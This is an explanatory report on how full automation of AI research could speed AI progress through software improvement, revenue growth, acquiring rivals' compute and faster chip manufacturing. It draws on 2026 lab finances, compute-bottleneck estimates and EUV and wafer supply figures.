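# How AI progress could speed up through revenue, rivals' compute and faster chip-making once AI research is automated

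## Why hardware still matters when AI does the research

AI developers improve their models by writing better software and by running it on more or better hardware. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and within some years they may be able to do all of it. Most writing about what would happen then deals with software, because a better algorithm can be used almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. But hardware progress could speed up too. A developer with far better models might earn enough to buy many more chips, or take over the chips of companies that have fallen behind, and its AI systems might help design and manufacture better ones.

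### What compute is for

Compute is the computing power available to train, run and experiment on AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres and can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Developers need compute for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), an overview by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. Experiments, often much smaller, test whether a change in method helps before researchers try it in a large run. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's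 own research. A chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others.

When AI systems do the research, inference replaces the work of salaried human researchers, and each automated researcher takes up chips for as long as it works. AI R&D (research and development) is fully automated once AI systems can do all of an AI developer's research and engineering work without human researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses nearly the same threshold: AI that could replace any R&D employee who works remotely.

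No developer is known to have reached that point by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of labour by agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of R&D work under only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

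### The direct channel

In the direct channel, automated researchers speed up AI progress by improving software on the hardware already in place. Once AI systems match expert researchers, a developer can run very many copies of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The copies find better algorithms, data and training methods, which make the next model a better researcher or cheaper to run. The developer then uses that model to help build the one after it.

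Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a field's output doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and fades on fixed hardware if r is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though the data behind them are thin. Chan and colleagues calculate that if those estimates hold and nothing else slows progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

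Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the overall speed-up in an August 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, titled *Ryan Greenblatt*. His median expectation was something like four or five years of AI progress in a single year, once AI systems roughly match the top human experts at AI R&D. He loosely compared five years of progress to the gap between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 of 2026.

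Greenblatt's reasoning also implies that much of ordinary progress comes from hardware. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and he puts Mythos 5 at a little over a thousand times as many. He thinks a model trained today with GPT-3's compute and the best current methods would match the best model of about three years ago. So more than six years of better methods, with no extra compute, would take a developer only about halfway from GPT-3 to the present frontier. To deliver five years of overall progress on a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have to find roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

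Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a range that includes this estimate. It describes an initial speed-up of more than three times as likely, and ten years of progress in one year as plausible but unlikely. These judgements rest on simple models and cannot be checked against an automated laboratory, because none exists.

### Waiting for experiments

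Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers, but ultimately rejects, the objection that if progress requires compute-heavy experiments, then past a certain point extra research labour achieves nothing without extra compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that because automated researchers use compute that could run experiments, a developer should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researcher.

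How much hardware limits AI research depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose them better. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportion, like flour and eggs in a recipe. When it is well above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research with two models and got opposite results. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so the loop could run on fixed hardware. The alternative model changes one assumption, to allow for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, and its estimate of σ is about zero.

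Nobody yet knows which assumption is right. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but also that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland give a reason to expect automated research to speed up progress even without more compute. They imagine a normal company with 4,000 staff, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. A slow company has the same total compute, but only 800 staff, a single week, and nobody better than today's median researcher. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less. An automated company also has the same total compute, but its 200,000 researchers all match the best humans and work fifty times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks the slow company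 is badly handicapped should expect the automated company to achieve far more than the normal one. Greenblatt guesses it would make about twenty times as much algorithmic progress.

The two cases may not mirror each other, and the post discusses several reasons why. For example, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much would gain very little. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the field has already worked with very different ratios of compute to labour. This reply is fair but incomplete. Researchers in 2012 made progress with very little compute each, but the leading models were small then, so a modest experiment could reach the frontier. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point.

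Developers can reduce the wait for compute. Forethought points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. A developer can also train smaller models and go through more rounds, though the final product would be somewhat worse. Still, Greenblatt thinks automated research is most likely to stall on the big experiments, which a developer can try only a few times. OpenAI also lists compute as a limit on its own research, one that may matter more as the other limits ease. Compute appears to be a real bottleneck, but how much it would slow research is unknown.

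The more a shortage of compute limits AI research, the more an extra chip is worth. But the indirect channels also need very capable AI, whether to bring in unusual revenue or to help design a chip, so a weak direct channel does not benefit them overall.

### What extra chips add

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A developer can double it by doubling its chips or by halving the number of operations its software needs for the same result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the research work that chips can supply at the current level of efficiency, and leaves out the compute that experiments need. The omission matters because a better algorithm can reduce the compute an experiment needs but doesn't add chips to run it on.

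Once AI research is automated, a developer can use new chips to run more copies of the automated researcher, which enlarges its research staff. More chips also allow a bigger training run, which makes each copy better. *Speed-up calculator* describes an online tool in which Tom Davidson of Forethought models both effects. In the tool, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to compute, and the productivity of each rises in proportion to training compute raised to a power, γ. If γ were 1, doubling compute would double both the number of researchers and the productivity of each.

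Extra AI copies get in one another's way. To allow for this, Greenblatt and Lifland assume in their comparison that a workforce fifty times as large is only about three times as useful (50 to the power 0.3), before any gain in speed or talent.

Davidson's tool covers the case in which the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating. The loop still speeds up software progress, because each improvement leads to a further, smaller one, and their combined effect multiplies the pace. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, AI progress as a whole becomes about 2.1 times as fast. The calculation assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. If compute stopped growing, progress in this case would slow down again.

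### The three indirect channels

An indirect channel is a way for automation to speed up progress by bringing a developer more or better hardware. We consider three such channels.

Revenue is the most familiar way for AI progress to speed up. Automated research gives the leading developer much better models. Customers pay more for these models or give them work that earlier models could not do. The developer's income rises faster than it otherwise would, and lenders and investors provide money based on the income they expect next. The developer orders chips and data-centre space, then uses them to train larger models and run more automated researchers. Each step involves delays, since customers take time to change how they work and chip-makers cannot expand at will.

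The leading AI developer could also gain compute by acquiring chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If automation opens a wide software lead, a chip will produce more value for the leader than for a trailing developer. The leader can then afford to outbid the trailing developer for it, by renting the capacity, buying it, or buying the company. This would give the leader more compute without a new factory, but it would not increase the world's total.

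The remaining channel is the chip industry. AI systems that can do AI research may also be able to do much of the work of chip designers and process engineers and, in time, with robots, some of the work of construction crews. Better designs yield more computing power per chip, better manufacturing yields more working chips from each factory, and faster construction yields more factories. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) compares the delays. For new software, the main delay is a training run of about three months. Putting new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The paper adds that a large jump in software first could shorten some of these times.

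### Measuring the gain in years of trend

AI revenue is already rising, developers spend much of it on chips, and each generation of chips is better than the last. Growth counts as acceleration only if it exceeds what would have occurred at recent rates. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles after automation and its compute triples in the following year. If its compute was already tripling every year, the revenue channel has added nothing to the speed of progress.

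A simple yardstick makes the channels comparable. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has grown by g to the power t. A one-time gain that multiplies compute by m is therefore worth the number of years the trend would have needed to produce the same multiple:

years of trend gained = ln(multiplier) / ln(annual growth factor)

If a developer's compute triples each year, roughly as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, then doubling it overnight, for example by buying a rival, puts the developer ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years ahead of trend, or about seven and a half months. A tenfold gain would put it 2.1 years ahead. The time gained grows only with the logarithm of the multiple, so when compute is already growing this fast, even a very large jump saves relatively little time.

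A lasting increase in the growth rate, unlike a single jump, widens the lead over the old trend every year. If compute began to quadruple each year instead of tripling, each calendar year would bring ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.26, years of growth at the old rate, adding about three months to the lead.

The yardstick measures only compute, which is one part of AI progress. If hardware accounts for half of that progress, as Davidson assumes, a 0.63-year gain in compute directly adds about 0.32 years of overall progress. The extra experiments and automated researchers add more, but how much depends on the size of the compute bottleneck, which is unsettled. The formula also gives a doubling three years after full automation the same score as one in the first month, although the direct channel may have ended by then.

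The choice of trend also matters. Greenblatt and Lifland expect compute growth to slow by around 2030, as the necessary investment becomes extreme and AI chips take up a growing share of chip factories' capacity. If compute were growing by only 50% a year, the same doubling would count as 1.7 years of trend. Measuring against recent rates creates a worse problem, because a channel that kept compute tripling when growth would otherwise have slowed would count as no gain, even though progress would have been slower without it.

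## How AI revenue pays for more compute

A better model earns more on the same chips. The surplus and the investment it attracts pay for more compute, which is used to train the next model. This loop repeats only if the next model is also better than what rivals sell. The 2026 accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how well each step works before AI R&D is fully automated.

### Revenue in 2026 against the trend

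AI companies often state revenue as a run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) puts Anthropic's figure at $65 billion for the end of July. Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September and reports $81 billion for the end of October.

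This is closer to trend than it looks, because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic grew tenfold in 2025. The table extends that growth rate from the end of 2025 and shows how many months ahead of the resulting trend Anthropic was.

| Date (2026) | Actual run rate | Run rate on the tenfold trend | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of April | $30 billion | $16 billion | 3.3 months |
| End of July | $65 billion | $34 billion | 3.3 months |
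| End of September | $71 billion | $51 billion | 1.8 months |
| End of October | $81 billion | $61 billion | 1.5 months |

The fast first quarter put Anthropic about three months ahead of trend, but by the end of October it had lost more than half of that lead. Tenfold annual growth requires about 21% a month, and even the strong October brought only 14%. Growth in 2025 was also uneven, so one fast quarter is poor evidence that the trend has changed. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that the run rate more than tripled between March and July, from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion. It then took the rest of the year to double.

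The surprise was much larger relative to Anthropic's own plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported in November that the company projected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026 and as much as $70 billion for 2028. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year. Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when revenue exceeds the plan, its compute bill doesn't rise to match.

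The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion in September and still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's target.

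Both slowdowns seem to have followed weak releases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, links OpenAI's stall to its newest model. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to 47% in the third quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to users disliking several Claude releases while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. These are commentators' explanations of two cases, but they fit the first step of the loop, in which revenue depends on how good a model is compared with competing models.

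### What a megawatt earns

Developers often measure data-centre capacity in megawatts of electric power. Epoch AI estimates that one megawatt of OpenAI's capacity supplied roughly 900 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in an August 2026 interview (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that a megawatt typically costs a developer $10–15 million a year, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. OpenAI, by contrast, had lost money on every answer when it ran GPT-4 on an earlier generation of chips.

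Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts at $12.5 million each and uses 40 of them to serve customers, which is the share Dylan Patel gives for a leading lab. At $50 million each, those 40 megawatts bring in $2 billion. The whole fleet costs $1.25 billion. That leaves $750 million, enough to rent another 60 megawatts for a year. In general:

growth paid for by revenue = (share serving customers × revenue per megawatt ÷ cost per megawatt) − 1

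Small changes in revenue per megawatt make a large difference to how much compute a developer can add. Later in the interview, Dylan Patel puts current revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt. At $35 million, the developer in the example could add only 12 megawatts, and at $30 million it could not quite pay for the fleet it has. It would need about $94 million per megawatt to triple its fleet in a year from revenue alone.

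Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale provides actual figures to compare with the example. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute. It therefore earned $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with $1.60 in the example. Serving customers took at most 27% of the compute, compared with 40% in the example, so Anthropic earned more on each chip it used for customers than the example assumes. After paying the cost of serving customers, it kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

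The example leaves out every cost except compute, and the other costs are large. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7.3 billion in those six months, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million. Salaries, marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude and other costs added up to more than the difference. Revenue had grown enough to cover nearly four times as much compute spending as a year earlier, but it left no operating surplus for the next expansion.

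### Why the next megawatt earns less

A developer deciding whether to expand needs to know what one more megawatt would earn. Average earnings per megawatt are a poor guide, partly because the next megawatt costs more. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company said this was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

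The next megawatt may also bring in less than the existing ones. If a developer has to cut its prices by 10% to sell 20% more, its revenue rises by only 8%. Each added megawatt then earns 40% of the old average, or $20 million if that average was $50 million. That is still enough if a megawatt costs $12.5 million, but not if it costs the $25 million or more that labs have paid for capacity at short notice.

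Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Between those quarters, its compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.24 of extra revenue. The same calculation one quarter earlier gives more than $3. Demand for Claude had surged in the spring, while older contracts largely fixed the amount of compute. In the summer the surge weakened just as expensive capacity arrived, so the fall doesn't mean that chips had become less useful. Average revenue per dollar of compute includes money earned because the model improved, which a developer cannot earn again by adding chips.

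Anthropic told investors that its customers consistently want more compute than it has, so a modest amount of new capacity might still sell at full price. A developer that hopes to double its compute cannot count on getting that price.

### Investors' money and the cost of the whole build-out

Investors have, in effect, paid little for most of the compute that Anthropic has used so far. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion, according to thezvi. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market debut and a related private sale in November brought in another $107.3 billion, more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Of this, $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make, sell or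 rent out AI hardware. Some of that money will return to them as orders, so the total overstates outside confidence in Anthropic.

OpenAI depends on investors for its running costs as well. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so revenue covered slightly less than half of its costs. In August, Dylan Patel had mentioned a belief that it might turn a profit that quarter.

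When an AI company's revenue rises, it can also raise more money from investors. At the offer price, the market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including staff options, or some 18 times its October revenue run rate. If that ratio held, another $10 billion of run rate would add about $185 billion to the company's value, and selling shares worth a twentieth of that increase would raise almost as much as the new revenue. Stalled revenue can likewise reduce what a company raises. OpenAI had set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by early December, with its revenue flat, it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

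AI labs' revenue is still small compared with what the industry spends on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets. Epoch AI estimates this capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Dylan Patel expects about $2 trillion in 2027. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $131 billion a year.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labs, which take only about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and mostly rent it. Dylan Patel expects each of the two to end the year with more than 5 gigawatts. At his prices, renting 10 gigawatts would cost $100–150 billion a year, about as much as their combined revenue run rate. But somebody else has to pay for the equipment first. He puts servers and networking at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, which takes roughly three to five years of rent to recover. A smaller cloud company usually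 signs a contract with a lab before building anything, then borrows against that contract.

Extra revenue therefore helps a developer get more compute mainly by making its promises to pay believable. Anthropic already has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Half of that falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing just to meet these bills, and only income beyond that could make its compute grow faster than planned.

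### Selling inference or doing research

Anthropic manages all its compute, for customers and research, as one pool. Labs seem to divide their compute quite differently. Anthropic uses at most 27% of its compute for paying customers, while Dwarkesh Patel guesses in a blog post that inference takes about half or more of OpenAI's compute spending.

In the interview, Dylan Patel gives the example of a lab with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027, earning $100 million a year per megawatt. Moving a tenth of its compute from customers to training would cost it $200 billion of annual revenue, and shareholders might object. Patel still expects labs to give customers a shrinking share of compute, because he thinks research does more for future profits. He believes this shift has already begun. Anthropic kept adding compute through the summer while its monthly revenue gains levelled off, and he infers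 that more of the new compute went to research, but weaker demand or lower prices could have produced the same pattern.

Full automation of AI R&D would make both uses of a chip more valuable. On the sales side, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of about a million office workers. At $100,000 each, that is $100 million per megawatt. In the blog post, he estimates that an H100-equivalent that did the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. Both estimates assume that wages hold up when millions of AI workers enter the market. He thinks they might, as they generally do after skilled immigration, but he admits that a shock this large and sudden could be different.

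Even revenue of $100 million per megawatt would not clearly count as acceleration. Doubling from $50 million in the year after the first half of 2026 would be slower growth than the year before, when Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose about 3.7-fold. Dylan Patel forecasts $70–80 million or more per megawatt at the end of 2027 even without an automated breakthrough.

An AI company can use a chip for automated research today, or sell the chip's output and use the revenue to get new chips much later. The faster automated research advances AI, the more progress the company gives up by waiting, and the stronger the case for keeping its chips for research. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making automated AI research its core business plan, so Anthropic may be inclined to do this.

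Higher revenue per megawatt reduces the conflict between using compute for customers and using it for research. Ignoring other costs, a developer that earns $50 million per megawatt must use a quarter of its compute for customers to pay for the whole fleet. At $100 million it needs only an eighth, so it can immediately move the other eighth to research without buying more compute. But this raises its research compute by just 17%, which is less than two months of growth if compute triples each year. Even if the developer stopped serving customers and moved the full quarter to research, it would gain only about three months.

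### Models held back from sale

All of this assumes that customers can buy the best models. In the August interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly holding back their best models, which he attributed to safety concerns and regulation. OpenAI had not yet released Astra and was not even using it widely inside the company.

The companies' public conduct also supports this. OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, Business Today reports. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, whatever the business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety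 after record IPO*.

In the same interview, Dylan Patel said that while a lab holds back its best model, rivals catch up with the one it sells, and its revenue per megawatt stalls or falls. The lab can then no longer outbid others for new compute. He thought labs could reach $100 million or more in revenue per megawatt if safety were no obstacle, and that holding back models would be the main thing keeping them well below that. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn fits this account because it followed the cancelled launch, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and lower prices would also explain it.

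How much revenue can speed up AI progress depends heavily on how long a developer waits to release its best model. Dylan Patel suggests that during a takeoff a lab might keep its best model about six months ahead of its public one, for safety and to stay ahead of rivals. If automated research made progress five times as fast, customers would be buying models that were behind by two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. The public models would still improve quickly, but they and the revenue from them would arrive half a year later. The revenue may then come too late to help the burst of progress that produced it, because the new chips would take even longer to arrive.

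Holding a model back from release indefinitely would be worse for the company's ability to fund more compute. Engineers could still use the model internally to help serve the public models more cheaply, and investors might pay for abilities that customers cannot buy. But OpenAI's reduced funding round suggests that investors watch sales closely.

### Competition and margins

Dwarkesh Patel points out that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. Several companies are now close to the front, and prices are falling. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic said it had preserved its margins because the model was also cheaper to run.

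Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. According to Dylan Patel, a newcomer can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, install the Chinese model Kimi and make money at $10–15 million per megawatt. Such sellers compete with the labs for both customers and chips, which helps push up the price of compute. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. At that rate, a lab that stopped improving its models for a year would keep a quarter to a half of its lead.

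PitchBook's analyst still expects large customers to stay, because they have built Claude into their work and rely on Anthropic's support. By September, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then. But Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and that many have no long-term contract to keep them from leaving.

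Automation could widen the gap between models or leave it as it is. If one developer automated its research well before the others, a rival six months behind could soon be years behind in capability, and the leader could charge more. If several did so at about the same time, competition would pass most of the gain to customers. Dylan Patel thinks users already capture most of the value AI creates. Dwarkesh Patel argues that expensive compute would favour the leader somewhat, because a weaker model that needs more chip time for the same task stops being good value when chip time is expensive.

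Lower prices need not reduce revenue if customers buy much more. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI compared AI with ordinary computing, whose share of US GDP rose to about 1% by 2000 and then declined because people who owned a computer or a phone had little use for another. AI might avoid this decline because it can replace labour. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, which leaves room for hardware's share to grow a hundredfold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code is already close to saturation. Even then, Anthropic would owe the minimum payments on most of its compute contracts whether or not it used the capacity, so it could use the idle chips for research for as long as its cash lasted.

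## Why more money does not at once buy more chips

A developer whose revenue jumps can order more chips the same day, but chip-makers decide years ahead how much to produce, based on the demand they expect. When buyers spend much more than chip-makers forecast, the buyers mostly compete for the same chips and push up the price.

### What a doubling of spending buys

The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. If e is constant, quantity is proportional to price raised to the power e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price raised to the power 1 + e. Putting the two together gives:

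multiple of compute bought = (multiple of spending)^(e / (1 + e))

Suppose all buyers together double their spending. If e is 0.2, the exponent is 0.2 / 1.2, or one sixth, so they get about 12% more compute at a price about 78% higher. If e is 1, they get about 41% more compute at a price about 41% higher. Both elasticities are illustrative.

The formula applies only to new chips, because the old ones are already running. If compute triples in a year, the chips added that year provide two-thirds of the year-end total. Buying 12% more of them raises the total by about 8%, which is less than a month of growth at that rate. Even if e is 1, the gain is less than three months of growth.

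A single developer can increase its compute by a larger percentage than the market as a whole can. Suppose it accounts for a third of all spending and doubles its own, while everyone else spends the same. With e at 0.2, the price rises by 27%, and the developer gets 57% more new compute while other buyers get 21% less. World supply grows by only 5%, so about three-quarters of the developer's gain comes from chips that others would have bought.

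### Where threefold growth comes from

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In his July 2026 blog post, Dwarkesh Patel split threefold annual growth into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new fabs) × 1.8 (wafers diverted from other devices) ≈ 3.0

A fab is a factory that prints chips on discs of silicon called wafers. AI chips need the most advanced fabs, which also make the processors for phones and laptops. AI companies have been outbidding phone and laptop makers for this capacity, but they can do so only until they have all of it. After that, compute can grow only through better chips (1.4 times a year) and new fabs (1.2 times a year), so growth falls to about 1.7 times a year. At that rate, compute would take just over two years to triple.

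Growth in the total stock of chips would slow gradually. If yearly production had been tripling and its growth suddenly fell to 1.7-fold a year, the stock would still grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third.

The factor for better chips looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50–100%. That works out to 1.2 to 1.6 times as much performance per dollar each year. But both figures are per dollar, and the breakdown needs computing power per wafer.

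New fabs may increase chip output by a factor of slightly more than 1.2 a year. The finest chip patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026 and planned 30% more for 2027. Dylan Patel estimated in March that chip-makers already had 250–300 EUV machines. On these figures, the number in use grows by 22–27% a year. Newer machines also work faster, but memory makers take some of them.

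The factor of 1.8 for diversion is too high for 2027. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will use just under 60% of the wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is moving nearly all of them to this process. This increase multiplies AI's wafers by only about 1.4, and taking all the remaining wafers would multiply them by a further 1.16. With 1.4 in place of 1.8, compute production grows about 2.4-fold in 2027. Even that estimate may be too high, because part of AI's rising share comes from Nvidia moving its chips from an older process.

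Forecasts of new data-centre capacity support the same conclusion. Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. If each year's chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's, the compute added annually grows 2.3-fold in 2027 and about twofold in 2028. This isn't independent confirmation, because Chiam and colleagues work at Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, and Dwarkesh Patel's post gives the same wafer shares. Much of what outsiders know about AI chip supply comes from SemiAnalysis's models.

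### EUV machines and their mirrors

In March, Dylan Patel calculated that it takes about three and a half EUV machines to supply one gigawatt of new AI chips every year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and all the wafers together need roughly 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do nearly 600,000 passes a year.

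Those machines cost around $1.2 billion, while the data-centre equipment they make possible costs about $50 billion. Buyers would pay more for the machines, but ASML cannot quickly build more. An EUV machine drops beads of molten tin, hits each one three times with a laser to produce light, and uses mirrors to direct the light onto a wafer that must stay in position to within about a nanometre. Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, around 18 per machine. Dylan Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people there do this work.

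He expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Chip-makers would then have about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made no other chips.

ASML has since raised its plans beyond that forecast. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that the company had planned capacity for 110 machines a year by 2028 and was considering perhaps a dozen more. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expected supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. ASML is expanding its manufacturing site in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't open until 2029. Until then, it must assemble machines faster, introduce quicker models and upgrade the machines its customers already have.

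Customers are buying those upgrades, which increase supply without a new factory. ASML's third-quarter revenue from servicing and improving installed machines exceeded its forecast by about €400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity as demand* (2026).

Fouquet also said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. He had an interest in reassuring investors, but he knows more about Zeiss's mirrors than an outside analyst. The bottleneck may now be ASML's own assembly.

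### Wafers

During 2026 and 2027, a shortage of finished cleanroom space limits chip production more than the supply of machines does. TSMC has added capacity within its existing space. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter. Chiam and colleagues expected these lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, with TSMC sending some production steps to other fabs.

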